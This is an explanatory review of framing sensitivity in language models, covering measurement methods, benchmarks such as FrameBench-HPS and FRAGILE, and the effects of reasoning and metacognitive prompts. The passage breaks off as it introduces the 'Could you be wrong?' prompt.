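# Reducing framing sensitivity in language models: prompts, fine-tuning, internal changes and memory, and what each costs

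## What framing sensitivity is and how it is measured

Framing sensitivity is a language model's tendency to change its answer when the wording changes but the facts and options stay the same. For example, a prompt, the text a user or developer gives the model, can say that a treatment has a 60% chance of success or a 40% chance of failure. These mean the same thing, yet models often give more cautious advice after the second. People ask these models medical, financial and legal questions, so two people with the same problem can get different advice because they phrased it differently.

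Developers can reduce framing sensitivity in several ways, and the easiest is to change the prompt. Fine-tuning continues the training of a trained model on a smaller set of chosen examples. Reinforcement learning has the model produce answers, scores them, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Researchers can also alter a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between reading the prompt and producing the next word. Judging these methods requires a definition of framing and a way to measure it, both of which originate in research on people.

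### The disease problem

The standard example comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine an outbreak that would kill 600 people unless the government acted, and to choose between two programs. One group of 152 students read that Program A would save 200 people, while Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose A. Another 155 students read that 400 people would die under Program C, while Program D had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Program C has the same outcome as Program A, but only 22% chose it.

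The expected number of survivors is 200 under every program, so neither choice is a mistake in itself, but it is inconsistent to switch between them when only the wording changes. Tversky and Kahneman compare this to looking at two mountains, where the taller one should not become the shorter one when the viewer moves. They explain the switch with prospect theory, in which people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further unit counts for less than the one before. Saving 200 people therefore feels more than a third as good as saving 600, which favors the sure option. Likewise, 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, which favors the gamble.

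The effect has replicated in people, but at a smaller size. A replication by 36 teams found an effect 53% to 67% as large as the original, according to *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025). Gaines also gave 1,000 Americans a COVID version of the choice in the autumn of 2020 and found a gap of only about 5 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance. Most other replications from that year found clear effects, so the effect in people is real but varies a good deal between studies.

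Researchers also dispute whether the two versions mean the same thing. A reader might take "200 people will be saved" as at least 200, and "400 people will die" as at least 400, in which case Program A is better than Program C. David Mandel proposed this reading and found a smaller effect after adding "exactly" to the options. Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated Mandel's test with about 98 participants per condition, two and a half times as many as Mandel had, and the effect stayed strong.

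### Frames, paraphrases, cues and information

Language model researchers use "framing" for several different changes to a prompt, and a good adviser would not treat them all alike. The table applies four of them to the sentence "There is a 60% chance that the investment will pay off."

| Change | Example | Should the advice change? |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent frame | "There is a 40% chance that the investment will not pay off." | No |
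| Plain paraphrase | "The investment has a 60% likelihood of paying off." | No |
| Cue | The original sentence, plus "I think the answer is yes." | No |
| Informative wording | "My accountant, who has read the books, warns of a 40% chance that it will not pay off." | Perhaps |

Two prompts form a frame pair if they state the same facts in different words, such as describing an outcome as a gain in one and a loss in the other. A cue leaves the facts unchanged and adds text that points to an answer without giving evidence for it. A model that follows cues is deferring to the user, and a remedy for that may not change how the model responds to gain and loss wording.

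The line between a new framing and a paraphrase is less clear. Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, use the stereotype "men are more rational than women" as an example. They count "women are more emotional than men", which turns the comparison around, as a new framing, but not "men are more logical than women", which only swaps in a near-synonym. The new framing is only loosely equivalent to the original, since a person can be both rational and emotional. The looser the equivalence, the harder it is to call a changed answer an error.

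Even strict logical equivalence may not be enough. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, point out that a listener learns two things from a statement: its content, and the fact that the speaker chose those words over others. Suppose a speaker is more likely to use frame A when some relevant condition C holds than when it does not:

P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C)

If the speaker has only frames A and B to choose from, Bayes' rule then gives

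P(C | "A") > P(C | "B")

If speakers are more likely to say A than B when C is true, a listener who hears A has reason to think C more likely, even if A and B are true in exactly the same circumstances. Sher and McKenzie call two frames information equivalent only when the choice between them supports no such inference, and they argue that rationality requires identical decisions only in that case. They find strong evidence of leaked information in attribute framing, where a speaker can describe the same proportion in two ways, such as calling beef 75% lean or 25% fat. They consider the evidence less clear for choices between a sure thing and a gamble, like the disease problem.

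When a researcher's script fills in the gain or loss sentence, the choice of words carries no information. A model cannot detect this, and in ordinary use the accountant's warning may deserve some weight. It is therefore easier to show with a benchmark that wording changes a model's answer than to show that it never should.

### Four measures and one example

Suppose a model advises twenty patients, ten men and ten women, about a treatment that works 60% of the time. It answers yes or no to whether each patient should take the treatment, once under a gain wording and once under a loss wording. In a third version, with the same odds, it agrees or disagrees with the statement that the patient should not take the treatment.

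| Wording | Treatment recommended to men | To women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "60% chance that it will work" | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 16 of 20 |
| "40% chance that it will not work" | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 10 of 20 |
| "This patient should not take it" (model disagrees) | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 6 of 20 |

The flip rate is the share of cases in which the model's choice changes between two wordings:

flip rate = (cases where answer 1 ≠ answer 2) / (all cases)

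Suppose that when the wording changes from gain to loss, seven of twenty patients lose their recommendation and one who had none receives one. The recommendation has changed in eight of the twenty cases, so the flip rate is 40%.

A distance between answer distributions ignores individual cases and compares how often each answer occurs overall. A common choice is the total variation distance, where P₁(a) and P₂(a) are the shares of answer a under the two wordings:

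D = ½ Σ |P₁(a) − P₂(a)|

Here the shares of yes are 0.8 and 0.5 and the shares of no are 0.2 and 0.5, so D = ½ (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. With two possible answers, D is the percentage-point gap that many papers report. It never exceeds the flip rate and is often lower, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If a model switched from yes to no for a quarter of patients and from no to yes for another quarter, D would be zero even though its advice to half of them had changed.

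Lim and colleagues designed framing disparity for studies of social bias. It takes any score of bias, computes it separately for positively and negatively worded prompts, and subtracts:

FD = Bias(positive wording) − Bias(negative wording)

The bias score is the recommendation rate for men minus the rate for women. It is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 under the gain wording and 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 under the loss wording, so FD = −0.2. The negative value means that the loss wording brings out more bias. Lim and colleagues found a difference in the same direction when they tested eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on BBQ, a test built on social stereotypes. Bias was on average twice as large for negatively worded questions. A model with an FD of zero can still be biased, since its bias may be the same under both wordings.

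The Syntactic Variation Index (SVI) comes from Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*. They present an ethical dilemma with a proposed decision in four patterns, among them "should" and "should not" do something, and run each pattern 30 times. Because agreeing that someone should act amounts to the same thing as disagreeing that they should not, they first convert every reply into endorsement or rejection of the action. With P(f) as the endorsement rate under wording f,

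SVI = highest P(f) − lowest P(f)

If the twenty patients are treated as repeated runs, the endorsement rates are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, and the SVI is 0.5. The third rate is corrected for negation, because the model agreed with the negated statement 14 times out of 20. Without that correction, the raw rates of "yes" and "agree" would be 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7, and the spread would appear to be only 0.3. Elkins and Chun call a score below 0.2 robust and a score of 0.5 or more highly fragile.

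### Why a changed answer needs two baselines

Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so they can contradict themselves even when the prompt stays the same. The repeat baseline is how often this happens. Suppose the model in the example received the gain wording twice and changed its advice to seven of the twenty patients. Eight changes between the gain and loss wordings would then be very little evidence of a framing effect.

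Noise alone can raise the SVI. A model that decided by coin toss would have a true endorsement rate of 50% under every wording. With 30 runs of each of four wordings, its SVI would still average about 0.19, because the index uses the highest and lowest of the four noisy rates. That is just below Elkins and Chun's threshold, so they also run a significance test. The mean SVI of 0.52 in their audit of 23 models is far above what coin tossing would produce.

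*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, October 2026) contains the most careful measurement against a repeat baseline. It introduced FrameBench-HPS, a benchmark of 240 invented scenarios split evenly between healthcare, finance, education or career, and legal or consumer matters. In one scenario, a user is thinking of putting $8,000 of $20,000 in savings into a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it will not. Each scenario appears with success probabilities of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, each in gain, loss and neutral wordings, for 2,880 prompts in all. The models had to recommend yes, no or uncertain.

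Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B. These models are all older than the strongest systems of late 2026. A model's recommendation changed between gain and loss wording in 32.4% of 6,644 complete groups, where a group is one scenario at one probability for one model. The rate was 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini, while the other six ranged from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 33.4% for GPT-5. Without GPT-4o-mini, the average is about 27%.

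Of these 2,153 changes, 98.1% involved "uncertain", and the model switched directly between yes and no in only 0.63% of groups. In 92% of the changes, the model was more cautious when the prompt mentioned failure. It went from uncertain under the gain wording to advising against the action under the loss wording in 1,301 groups, and from yes to uncertain in another 681. Three annotators who did not know which wording had produced each response also rated the loss responses as presenting more risk, 3.51 against 3.24 on a five-point scale.

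To measure how often answers change when the wording stays the same, Zhang and colleagues ran a smaller test with 32 scenarios, conversational rewrites of the prompts, and three of the models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model answered every prompt three times. Two runs of the same wording disagreed 7.1% of the time, even at temperature 0, the setting that minimizes randomness. A gain-framed run and a loss-framed run disagreed 34.3% of the time. Noise therefore accounts for at most about a fifth of the disagreement between gain and loss framings, and 7% is a sensible target for any remedy. Stating both probabilities in the prompt reduced that disagreement to 6.7%.

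The answer format also affects what such a test can measure. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave models four scenarios resembling the disease problem and made them choose between a safe and a risky option. With no further information to consult, the six models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often under loss wording than under gain wording. GPT-4o-mini's gap was 60 points, but in FrameBench-HPS it reversed directly between yes and no in only 2% of groups. The tasks differ in other ways too, but a model that may answer "uncertain", as in FrameBench-HPS, can change its answer without reversing it.

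Chandramouli and Gernand's results also show the need for a paraphrase baseline, which measures how much answers change between two wordings of the same frame. They tested two paraphrases of each original scenario, keeping the numbers and the frame the same. Across these versions, the gain-loss gap changed by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. Researchers who use only one sentence per frame therefore cannot tell whether a model responded to the loss frame or to the particular wording of that sentence.

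FrameBench-HPS does better here on average, since the overall rate was similar for the conversational rewrites (34.2%) and the original templates (36.8%). Individual models varied more. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its recommendation in 32.6% of groups in the main test and in 14.1% of the conversational comparisons, which came from a much smaller set of scenarios. Comparing overall rates also does not measure how often the advice on one scenario differs between two gain wordings, so it only partly replaces a paraphrase baseline.

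### What averages and scoring methods can hide

A model's answers to individual questions can change with the framing while its average accuracy stays nearly the same. Kim, Bean and colleagues built a benchmark to expose this in *Framing QA* (September 2026). They took 756 cases from law, medicine, finance and simulated robotics and asked about each in many ways, without changing the facts. In one case, a person wants to sue a chain store whose local branch has closed. The questions include "Is this a courts question?", the negated "This is not a courts question, correct?", and the same pair with "consumer", a wrong category, in place of "courts". Some versions add a premise that favors one category.

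Kim and colleagues tested nine open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Phi families. Average accuracy on yes-no questions ranged from 52.4% to 61.0%, but every model scored 0.0% on strict accuracy, which counts a case only if the model answers every version of it correctly. On multiple-choice questions, average accuracy ranged from 48.0% to 60.3% and strict accuracy from 1.4% to 35.2%.

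The zero on the strict test is weaker evidence of framing sensitivity than it appears. Average accuracy on yes-no questions was near 55%, barely better than guessing, and each case comes in more than fifty yes-no versions. Even a model that got 95% of them right, with errors falling at random, would pass the strict test on only about 6% of cases. The multiple-choice figures are better evidence because accuracy on neutral questions was 55% to 62%, well above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Accuracy was 70% to 90% when the question named the right option and 48% to 62% when it named a wrong one.

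Naming an option, or adding a premise that favors it, is also closer to a cue than to a frame as defined above. Kim and colleagues disagree. They distinguish their effect from sycophancy, the tendency to please the user, because the assumption is part of the question and involves no social pressure. The distinction is reasonable, but asking whether the answer is "consumer" still does more than restate the facts. The benchmark therefore measures consistency under frames, cues and negation together, and its scores are not estimates of gain-loss framing alone.

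Measurement can also overstate sensitivity. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how researchers score answers. One common method takes the listed option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer and ignores the model's written reply. Another searches the reply for an exact pattern and marks a correct answer wrong if the model phrased it differently. Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and had a second language model judge whether each reply matched the correct answer in meaning.

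On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under probability scoring. The standard deviation was 0.28, compared with 0.005 under the judge. The two methods agreed on the MATH benchmark, where the conventional scorer already recognized equivalent expressions. Poor scoring can evidently create most of an apparent effect, which is a reason to doubt older reports of extreme sensitivity to prompt format.

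A model's average accuracy can stay stable while its correctness on individual questions changes. Hua and colleagues also had people check the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, correctness was the same every time, which they present as strong agreement. For the other 27%, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, correctness stayed the same for only 52%. Even Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, where its average accuracy barely changed, was right under some templates and wrong under others on 14% of the questions.

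These were also template changes, such as numbering the options instead of lettering them, on questions with a correct answer. Hua and colleagues did not compare gain and loss framings. Their criticism applies less to FrameBench-HPS, where models had to enter yes, no or uncertain in a fixed field, and 20,079 of the 20,111 recorded responses were valid.

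## Reasoning before answering

Having a model write out its reasoning before it answers may reduce framing sensitivity. A user can prompt for this written reasoning, called chain-of-thought, by adding a phrase such as "think step by step". Developers can also train a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering even when the prompt does not ask for it. Prompting and training do not always have the same effect, so it matters which a study tested.

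Written reasoning could help because each word a language model produces depends on all the text before it, including what the model has already written. A model given the loss version of the disease problem might write that if 400 of 600 people die, 200 survive, and that a one-third chance of saving all 600 also saves 200 on average. It would arrive at the same two numbers from the gain version. The prompts would still differ, but the text just before the answer would be almost identical, which makes the same answer more likely.

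The model could instead reason in the frame's terms. Given the loss wording, it might argue that nobody should accept 400 certain deaths while there is a chance of preventing them, and choose the gamble. Given the gain wording, it might argue that nobody should gamble with 200 lives that are certain to be saved, and choose the sure option. Both arguments sound sensible, but a model that made them would be just as inconsistent as one that answered without reasoning. Correct arithmetic does not rule this out, because both programs have the same expected number of survivors and the wording can still influence which one the model chooses.

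### Models trained to reason

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared how 20 models and 360 people in the United States chose between two gambles. Fourteen of the models were finished, and six were intermediate training checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Each model answered every question ten times.

The reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always chose the option with the higher expected payoff. Their choices correlated with those of an ideal payoff maximizer at 0.86 to 1. The correlation was below 0.5 for the conversational models GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, and 0.14 for people. Ge and colleagues also report that gain and loss framing strongly affected the conversational models but not the reasoning models.

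That last finding should be interpreted with care because the gain and loss versions described different outcomes. Both versions used the same amounts in three pairs of gambles, but the loss version put "Lose" in front of each amount.

| Option A | Option B | Expected amount, A and B | Better as a gain | Better as a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33.00 and 32.64 | A | B |
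| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 | A | B |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 and 0.80 | B | A |

Winning 100 and losing 100 are different facts, so these are not frame pairs. Ge and colleagues allowed for the reversal in their formula, where P(A) is the share of runs in which the model chose option A:

frame consistency = 1 − average of |P(A as a gain) − (1 − P(A as a loss))|

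A model that always follows the expected payoff picks opposite options in the two versions and gets a perfect score of 1, while a model that always chose A would get 0. In a true frame pair, however, the consistent model picks the same option both times. The formula also gives a perfect score on the second pair to someone who takes the certain gain of 3,500 but gambles when facing the certain loss, the shift toward risk that prospect theory describes. This may partly explain why people appeared less sensitive to framing than the conversational models.

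The experiment shows that reasoning models calculate the expected payoff and act on it, for losses as well as gains. They should also ignore rewording of the outcomes, as long as one option has a better expected payoff. One option did in all three pairs, so the experiment cannot show what reasoning models do when the options tie.

To find out why the two groups differ, Ge and colleagues compared open models from the same family. They fitted each model's choices to an equation in which U is the value of an option to the model:

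P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(U(A) − U(B))))

The parameter β measures how reliably the model picks the option it values more. When β is near 0, the model chooses at random, and at 1,000, the highest value allowed, it almost always picks the higher-valued option.

| Model family | Conversational version: β for gains, losses | Reasoning version: β for gains, losses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57, 0.01 | 1,000, 403 |
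| Qwen3 30B | 56, 0.01 | 726, 1,000 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 215, 121 | 1,000, 1,000 |

The two conversational Qwen models chose almost at random between losses, while their reasoning versions did not. Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is the main difference between the groups.

The Olmo models complicate this. The conversational version started from a checkpoint that its developers had already trained to reason. That checkpoint had a β of 1,000 for gains and 509 for losses, which fell to 309 and 130 after the first stage of conversational training. Either the later training undid part of the earlier training, or the benefit depends on the model reasoning at length when it answers. The reasoning versions had been trained to reason and also reasoned at length when answering, so comparing them with the conversational version cannot separate the two explanations.

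### Asking for reasoning in the prompt

Ge and colleagues also tested prompted reasoning by asking for the choice alone, with one sentence of explanation, or with a brief mathematical explanation. One sentence brought most models closer to the expected payoff, but a mathematical explanation often helped less. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse with either explanation than with the choice alone. The prompt asked for "A" or "B" plus an explanation, so a conversational model may have chosen first and justified its choice afterwards. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test choosing first and explaining first separately.

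Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025), in *More or Less Wrong*, tested prompted reasoning on questions with a correct answer. Their benchmark, MathComp, has 300 pairs of short arithmetic problems. In one pair, a person cleans for 8 hours on Monday, half as long on Wednesday and twice as long on Saturday, for a total of 28 hours. The model has to say whether a second person's total is more, less or equal. Each pair comes with 14 prompts. Some are neutral, some ask directly whether someone spent "more", "less" or "equal", and some include a remark such as "Person A often spends more", which is closer to a cue than to a frame.

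Shafiei and colleagues measured how often a model drifts toward a particular wrong answer y:

directional error(y) = (cases where the model wrongly answers y) / (cases where y is wrong)

The tests covered GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Haiku 3.5 and two small Qwen2.5 models. With a neutral prompt at the beginning and one-word answers, the rate of errors toward "more" ranged from 26% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 93% for the smallest Qwen model. Errors toward "equal" were rare under neutral prompts but reached 94% when the prompt used the word "equal". Free-form reasoning brought most error rates below 30%, although the word in the prompt still had a small effect.

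Reasoning helped less when the models had to return it in a fixed format, with one field for the reasoning and another for the answer. Shafiei and colleagues read these replies and found that the models had often calculated correctly and then worded the answer to match the prompt. If Person B spends more than Person A and the prompt emphasizes "less", a model may reply that Person A spends less than Person B. This is true, but it is counted as an error because the benchmark's expected answer compares Person B with Person A.

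Some of the remaining "framing effect" is therefore confusion about who is being compared with whom. The same confusion may explain an odd result for one-word answers. Remarks containing "less" raised Claude Sonnet 3.7's errors toward "more" from 26% to 51%. If Person A usually spends less, then Person B usually spends more, so the model may have answered "more" because the remark implied it.

Shafiei and colleagues also obtained the final answer differently in the two formats. For free-form replies, they used GPT-4o-mini to extract the answer from the reasoning, a step that could have corrected such mix-ups. For fixed-format replies, they used the answer field. A person who reads the whole reply would probably notice a mix-up, but software that reads only the answer field would not.

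### Ethical dilemmas

Many of the questions on which people want advice have no right answer, unlike arithmetic problems. Elkins and Chun compared models with and without reasoning as part of an audit of 39,975 decisions on 14 ethical dilemmas. They kept the prompt, temperature and number of runs the same. The table gives the Syntactic Variation Index (0 means full consistency) for Grok 4.1 Fast and Kimi K2. Each domain has two dilemmas.

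| Domain | Grok, no reasoning | Grok, reasoning | Kimi, no reasoning | Kimi, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Medical | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Education | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Business | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Science | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| War | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| Law | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.32 |

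Reasoning halved Grok's average fragility and slightly lowered Kimi's, but its effects on individual sets of dilemmas were large and went in both directions. On the war dilemmas, Grok was perfectly consistent without reasoning but fragile with it, while Kimi improved. On the legal dilemmas, Grok improved and Kimi got much worse. These changes are well above the 0.19 that coin tossing would produce.

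The prompt told every model to think first, but the answer template put the decision before the reasoning, so a model without a separate reasoning stage had to give its decision before explaining it. The comparison is therefore between models that reason in advance and models that do not, and Elkins and Chun warn that the versions may also differ in their training. They dropped a third reasoning model, Qwen3 235B Thinking, because only 62% of its replies were usable.

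Part of the improvement may come from the model reading the sentence correctly rather than from steadier ethical judgment. A model that disagrees with every proposal gets the worst possible score, because it disagrees with both "they should rob the store" and "they should not rob the store". Reasoning could fix this just by making the model work out what the negation means.

### A benchmark where reasoning appeared to backfire

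*Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that asking for reasoning increases framing sensitivity. Its benchmark, FRAGILE, contains 24,070 two-option decisions about moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. Other language models rewrote each decision in up to three ways.

| Framing | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value-tinted narration | Which values the scenario brings out | "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate" |
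| Temporal slice | How soon the consequences seem to arrive | One option gets phrases like "right now", the other "in the long run" |
| Narrative vividness | How concrete an option feels | "censor the post" becomes "hit censor, stopping it from spreading" |

The rewriting always worked against the model's original choice. In the temporal version, for example, the rejected option received the short-term wording. A second language model gave the rewrites high scores for preserving the facts, but some of the published examples change more than the wording. In one, an option to fund a community's immediate needs became an option to fund its "enduring needs", which is a different policy. Temporal wording also reversed 79% of Llama 3.1 8B's triage decisions, and whether an option works immediately is relevant in an emergency. Many of these flips would be reasonable responses to the rewritten text.

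Hwang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, all small models from 2024. They included a paraphrase baseline, which many studies omit. Value-tinted narration flipped 36% to 47% of decisions, compared with 18% to 22% for paraphrases. Vivid narration flipped no more decisions than paraphrasing did.

They then added either a request for reasoning or an instruction to evaluate the options objectively. With the request for reasoning, Llama's flip rate for value-tinted narration rose from 39.9% to 60.1%, and Qwen's overall rate rose from 32.3% to 58.3%. The next table shows the flip rates with and without the objectivity instruction.

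| Framing | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-tinted | 39.9% → 53.2% | 36.3% → 52.9% | 47.2% → 52.7% |
| Temporal | 30.2% → 52.7% | 23.0% → 55.1% | 37.9% → 52.9% |
| Vividness | 17.4% → 46.2% | 8.6% → 48.7% | 14.0% → 53.5% |

Nearly all the new flip rates are close to 50%, the rate at which two random answers to a two-option question would differ. The rates also now barely depend on the kind of framing, which suggests that something other than the framing caused most of the new flips. If the instruction had made the models more sensitive to framing, we would expect value-tinted narration to still cause many more flips than vividness.

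One possible explanation is a mismatch between the answers being compared. A fair test would ask the model to reason about both the framed and the unframed scenario. Hwang and colleagues do not say that they collected new unframed answers for each added prompt. If they reused the original ones, a flip could come from the frame, or from a request for reasoning that would have changed the answer even without the frame. They write that these prompts work by shifting "the base response distribution itself", which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

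If they did collect new unframed answers, the most likely explanation is that the prompts made the models' choices close to random. The reasoning condition allowed 150 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 110 words, and a small model may not reach a clear answer within that limit. They would need to rerun the paraphrase baseline under the same prompts to separate noise from framing, and they do not report doing so.

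However, the procedure does not push flip rates toward 50% for every added instruction. A general instruction to rely on one's values, placed in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), lowered the overall flip rates to between 21% and 22%. Another result is also odd. The larger Llama 3.1 70B flipped in 86% of cases before any remedy, with nearly the same rate for all three kinds of framing. Random answers would produce far fewer flips, and it is hard to see why vivid wording would reverse nearly every decision of a large model when it hardly affected the small ones. Hwang and colleagues then developed VALIGN, a remedy that alters internal activations, partly because the prompts had failed. Their results are not good evidence that reasoning increases framing sensitivity, but they do not show that it helps either.

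### Calculation and judgment

The positive results come mostly from questions that a model can answer by calculation, and the mixed ones from questions that require judgment. This could explain much of the disagreement, because reasoning would help a model work out a number or the meaning of a negated sentence, but not decide how much risk is acceptable.

FrameBench-HPS, the benchmark of high-stakes advice, is a good test because a model only has to subtract one percentage from 100. Yet Zhang and colleagues found that the reasoning models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed their recommendations in about a third of groups. GPT-4.1-mini, which is not a reasoning model, had a slightly lower rate of 29.2%. Ge and colleagues, by contrast, found Gemini 2.5 Pro insensitive to framing.

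A simple model of advice shows how this can happen. Suppose an adviser recommends an action if the chance of success p is above an upper threshold, advises against it if p is below a lower threshold, and is uncertain in between. Reasoning can ensure that p is 60% under both wordings. But if talk of failure makes the adviser more cautious, the thresholds go up and the advice can still change. The results of Zhang and colleagues fit this model, since nearly all the changes were into or out of "uncertain". Better mathematics would not fix this, because GPT-5 can already work out that a 40% chance of failure means a 60% chance of success.

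The option to answer "uncertain" may also explain part of the difference between benchmarks. Gemini 3 Flash scored a perfect 0.00 in Elkins and Chun's audit, where it had to agree or disagree, but changed its recommendation in 23.4% of the FrameBench-HPS groups.

In some of their questions, Ge and colleagues replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs, so the model had to estimate the odds before it could calculate the expected payoff. GPT-5.1 still mostly followed the expected payoff, but for the small Qwen2.5 math model, β fell from 1,000 to 7 for gains and from 403 to 0.82 for losses. The harder calculation seems to have removed much of the benefit. But some of these choices may have been sensible, because the worse gamble can look better by chance in a sample of 20 payoffs.

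None of this proves the explanation. Zhang and colleagues did not test GPT-5 with and without reasoning, so the model might have done even worse without reasoning. Reasoning also made Grok less consistent on the war dilemmas but more consistent on the education ones, although both call for judgment.

A better test would give one model true frame pairs in which the options tie, with its reasoning turned on and then off. Chandramouli and Gernand have suitable scenarios, including two in which both options save 200 units on average. But they had all six models answer directly and turned off the thinking step of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even without that step, Gemini had the smallest gap between gain and loss wording, at 27 percentage points. Repeating the test with the step turned on would show whether reasoning closes the gap when calculation favors neither option. The strongest models of late 2026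 would also be worth testing, since they are newer than any discussed here.

### Tokens and delay

Reasoning makes every answer longer. Hwang and colleagues allowed one token for a plain answer and 150 for an answer with reasoning. Zhang and colleagues set a limit of 1,500 tokens for most models but raised it to 8,192 for Qwen3-VL-235B, which writes out a long reasoning trace. These are upper limits, and replies are often shorter.

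Providers usually charge for reasoning tokens as they do for the rest of the reply, so longer reasoning costs more. It also takes more time, because the model produces tokens one after another. At an assumed 50 tokens per second, 150 tokens take 3 seconds, 1,500 take half a minute and 8,192 take almost three minutes. The added cost and delay may be acceptable for a single medical or financial question, but they add up in software that makes thousands of decisions a day. A developer could save much of the expense by using long reasoning only for questions with a calculable answer, where the evidence for it is strongest.

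## Prompts that ask the model to question its own judgment

A model that gets the arithmetic right can still give more cautious advice when a prompt mentions failure. A metacognitive prompt is meant to correct this by having the model check its own judgment for error or bias. It doesn't require training the model, so any user can write one. The user can warn the model about a bias in advance, question its answer afterwards, give it a fixed series of checks, or have it rewrite the question before answering.

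### What a correction requires

To correct for a frame, a model has to detect it, identify which way it shifts the answer, and adjust by the right amount. Suppose a model scores a treatment from 0 to 100 and recommends it at 55 or above. Neutral wording produces a score of 60, gain wording adds 10, and loss wording subtracts 10. The table shows what could happen after a warning about framing.

| Correction | Score, gain wording | Score, loss wording | Recommended? |
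|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 50 | Yes, no |
| 10 points against each frame | 60 | 60 | Yes, yes |
| 25 points against each frame | 45 | 75 | No, yes |
| 20 points lower for both | 50 | 30 | No, no |

The third row shows an over-correction. If each frame shifts the score by b and the model corrects by c, the remaining gap between frames is 2|b − c|. A correction more than twice as large as the bias therefore leaves the model less consistent than it was without a warning.

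In the last row, the warning only makes the model more cautious. The model now gives the same advice under both wordings, but the wording still moves the score by 20 points. The model also no longer recommends the treatment, which it would recommend under neutral wording. A researcher who measured only the flip rate would count this as a success.

### Warnings that name the bias

The simplest metacognitive prompt adds one sentence, such as "Please answer the following question while being aware of order bias." Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, took this method, called AwaRe, from research on online workers who label data. They also tried SoPro, which has the model answer as it believes most people would. They tested six biases, none of them framing, on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the tests are now mainly of historical interest.

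The models compared pairs of answers written by other models. In the test for the bandwagon effect, the prompt claimed that most people preferred one answer, and in a second run it claimed they preferred the other. The table shows how often a model sided with the claimed majority both times.

| Added instruction | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 21.4% |
| Give reasons | 36.8% | 16.5% |
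| AwaRe | 26.0% | 14.2% |
| SoPro | 95.5% | 25.5% |

AwaRe helped both models, but random choices would score 25%, so GPT-3.5's result does not prove that it judged the answers on their merits. SoPro's failure is easy to explain, because the prompt already included the majority's opinion.

A frame is harder for a model to ignore than a cue such as a claim that most people hold a certain view. The claim is easy to recognize because it has its own sentence, whereas the frame is part of the sentence that states the facts.

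A warning can change order bias without reducing it. GPT-4 picked whichever answer came first in 6.2% of pairs and whichever came second in 9.0%. With AwaRe, these rates were 4.3% and 11.0%, so the total stayed at about 15%. On answer length, GPT-4 went from slightly favoring longer answers to slightly favoring shorter ones, which looks like a small over-correction.

Sumita and colleagues point out that AwaRe requires the user to know which bias to expect. Naming the bias helps the model recognize it, but the model still has to work out the direction and size of the correction.

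### Asking "could you be wrong?"

A user who does not know which bias to expect can follow any answer with "Could you be wrong?" Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, borrowed the idea from research showing that people often judge better after considering why they might be mistaken. Hills tried it on GPT-4o in July 2025 with three examples:

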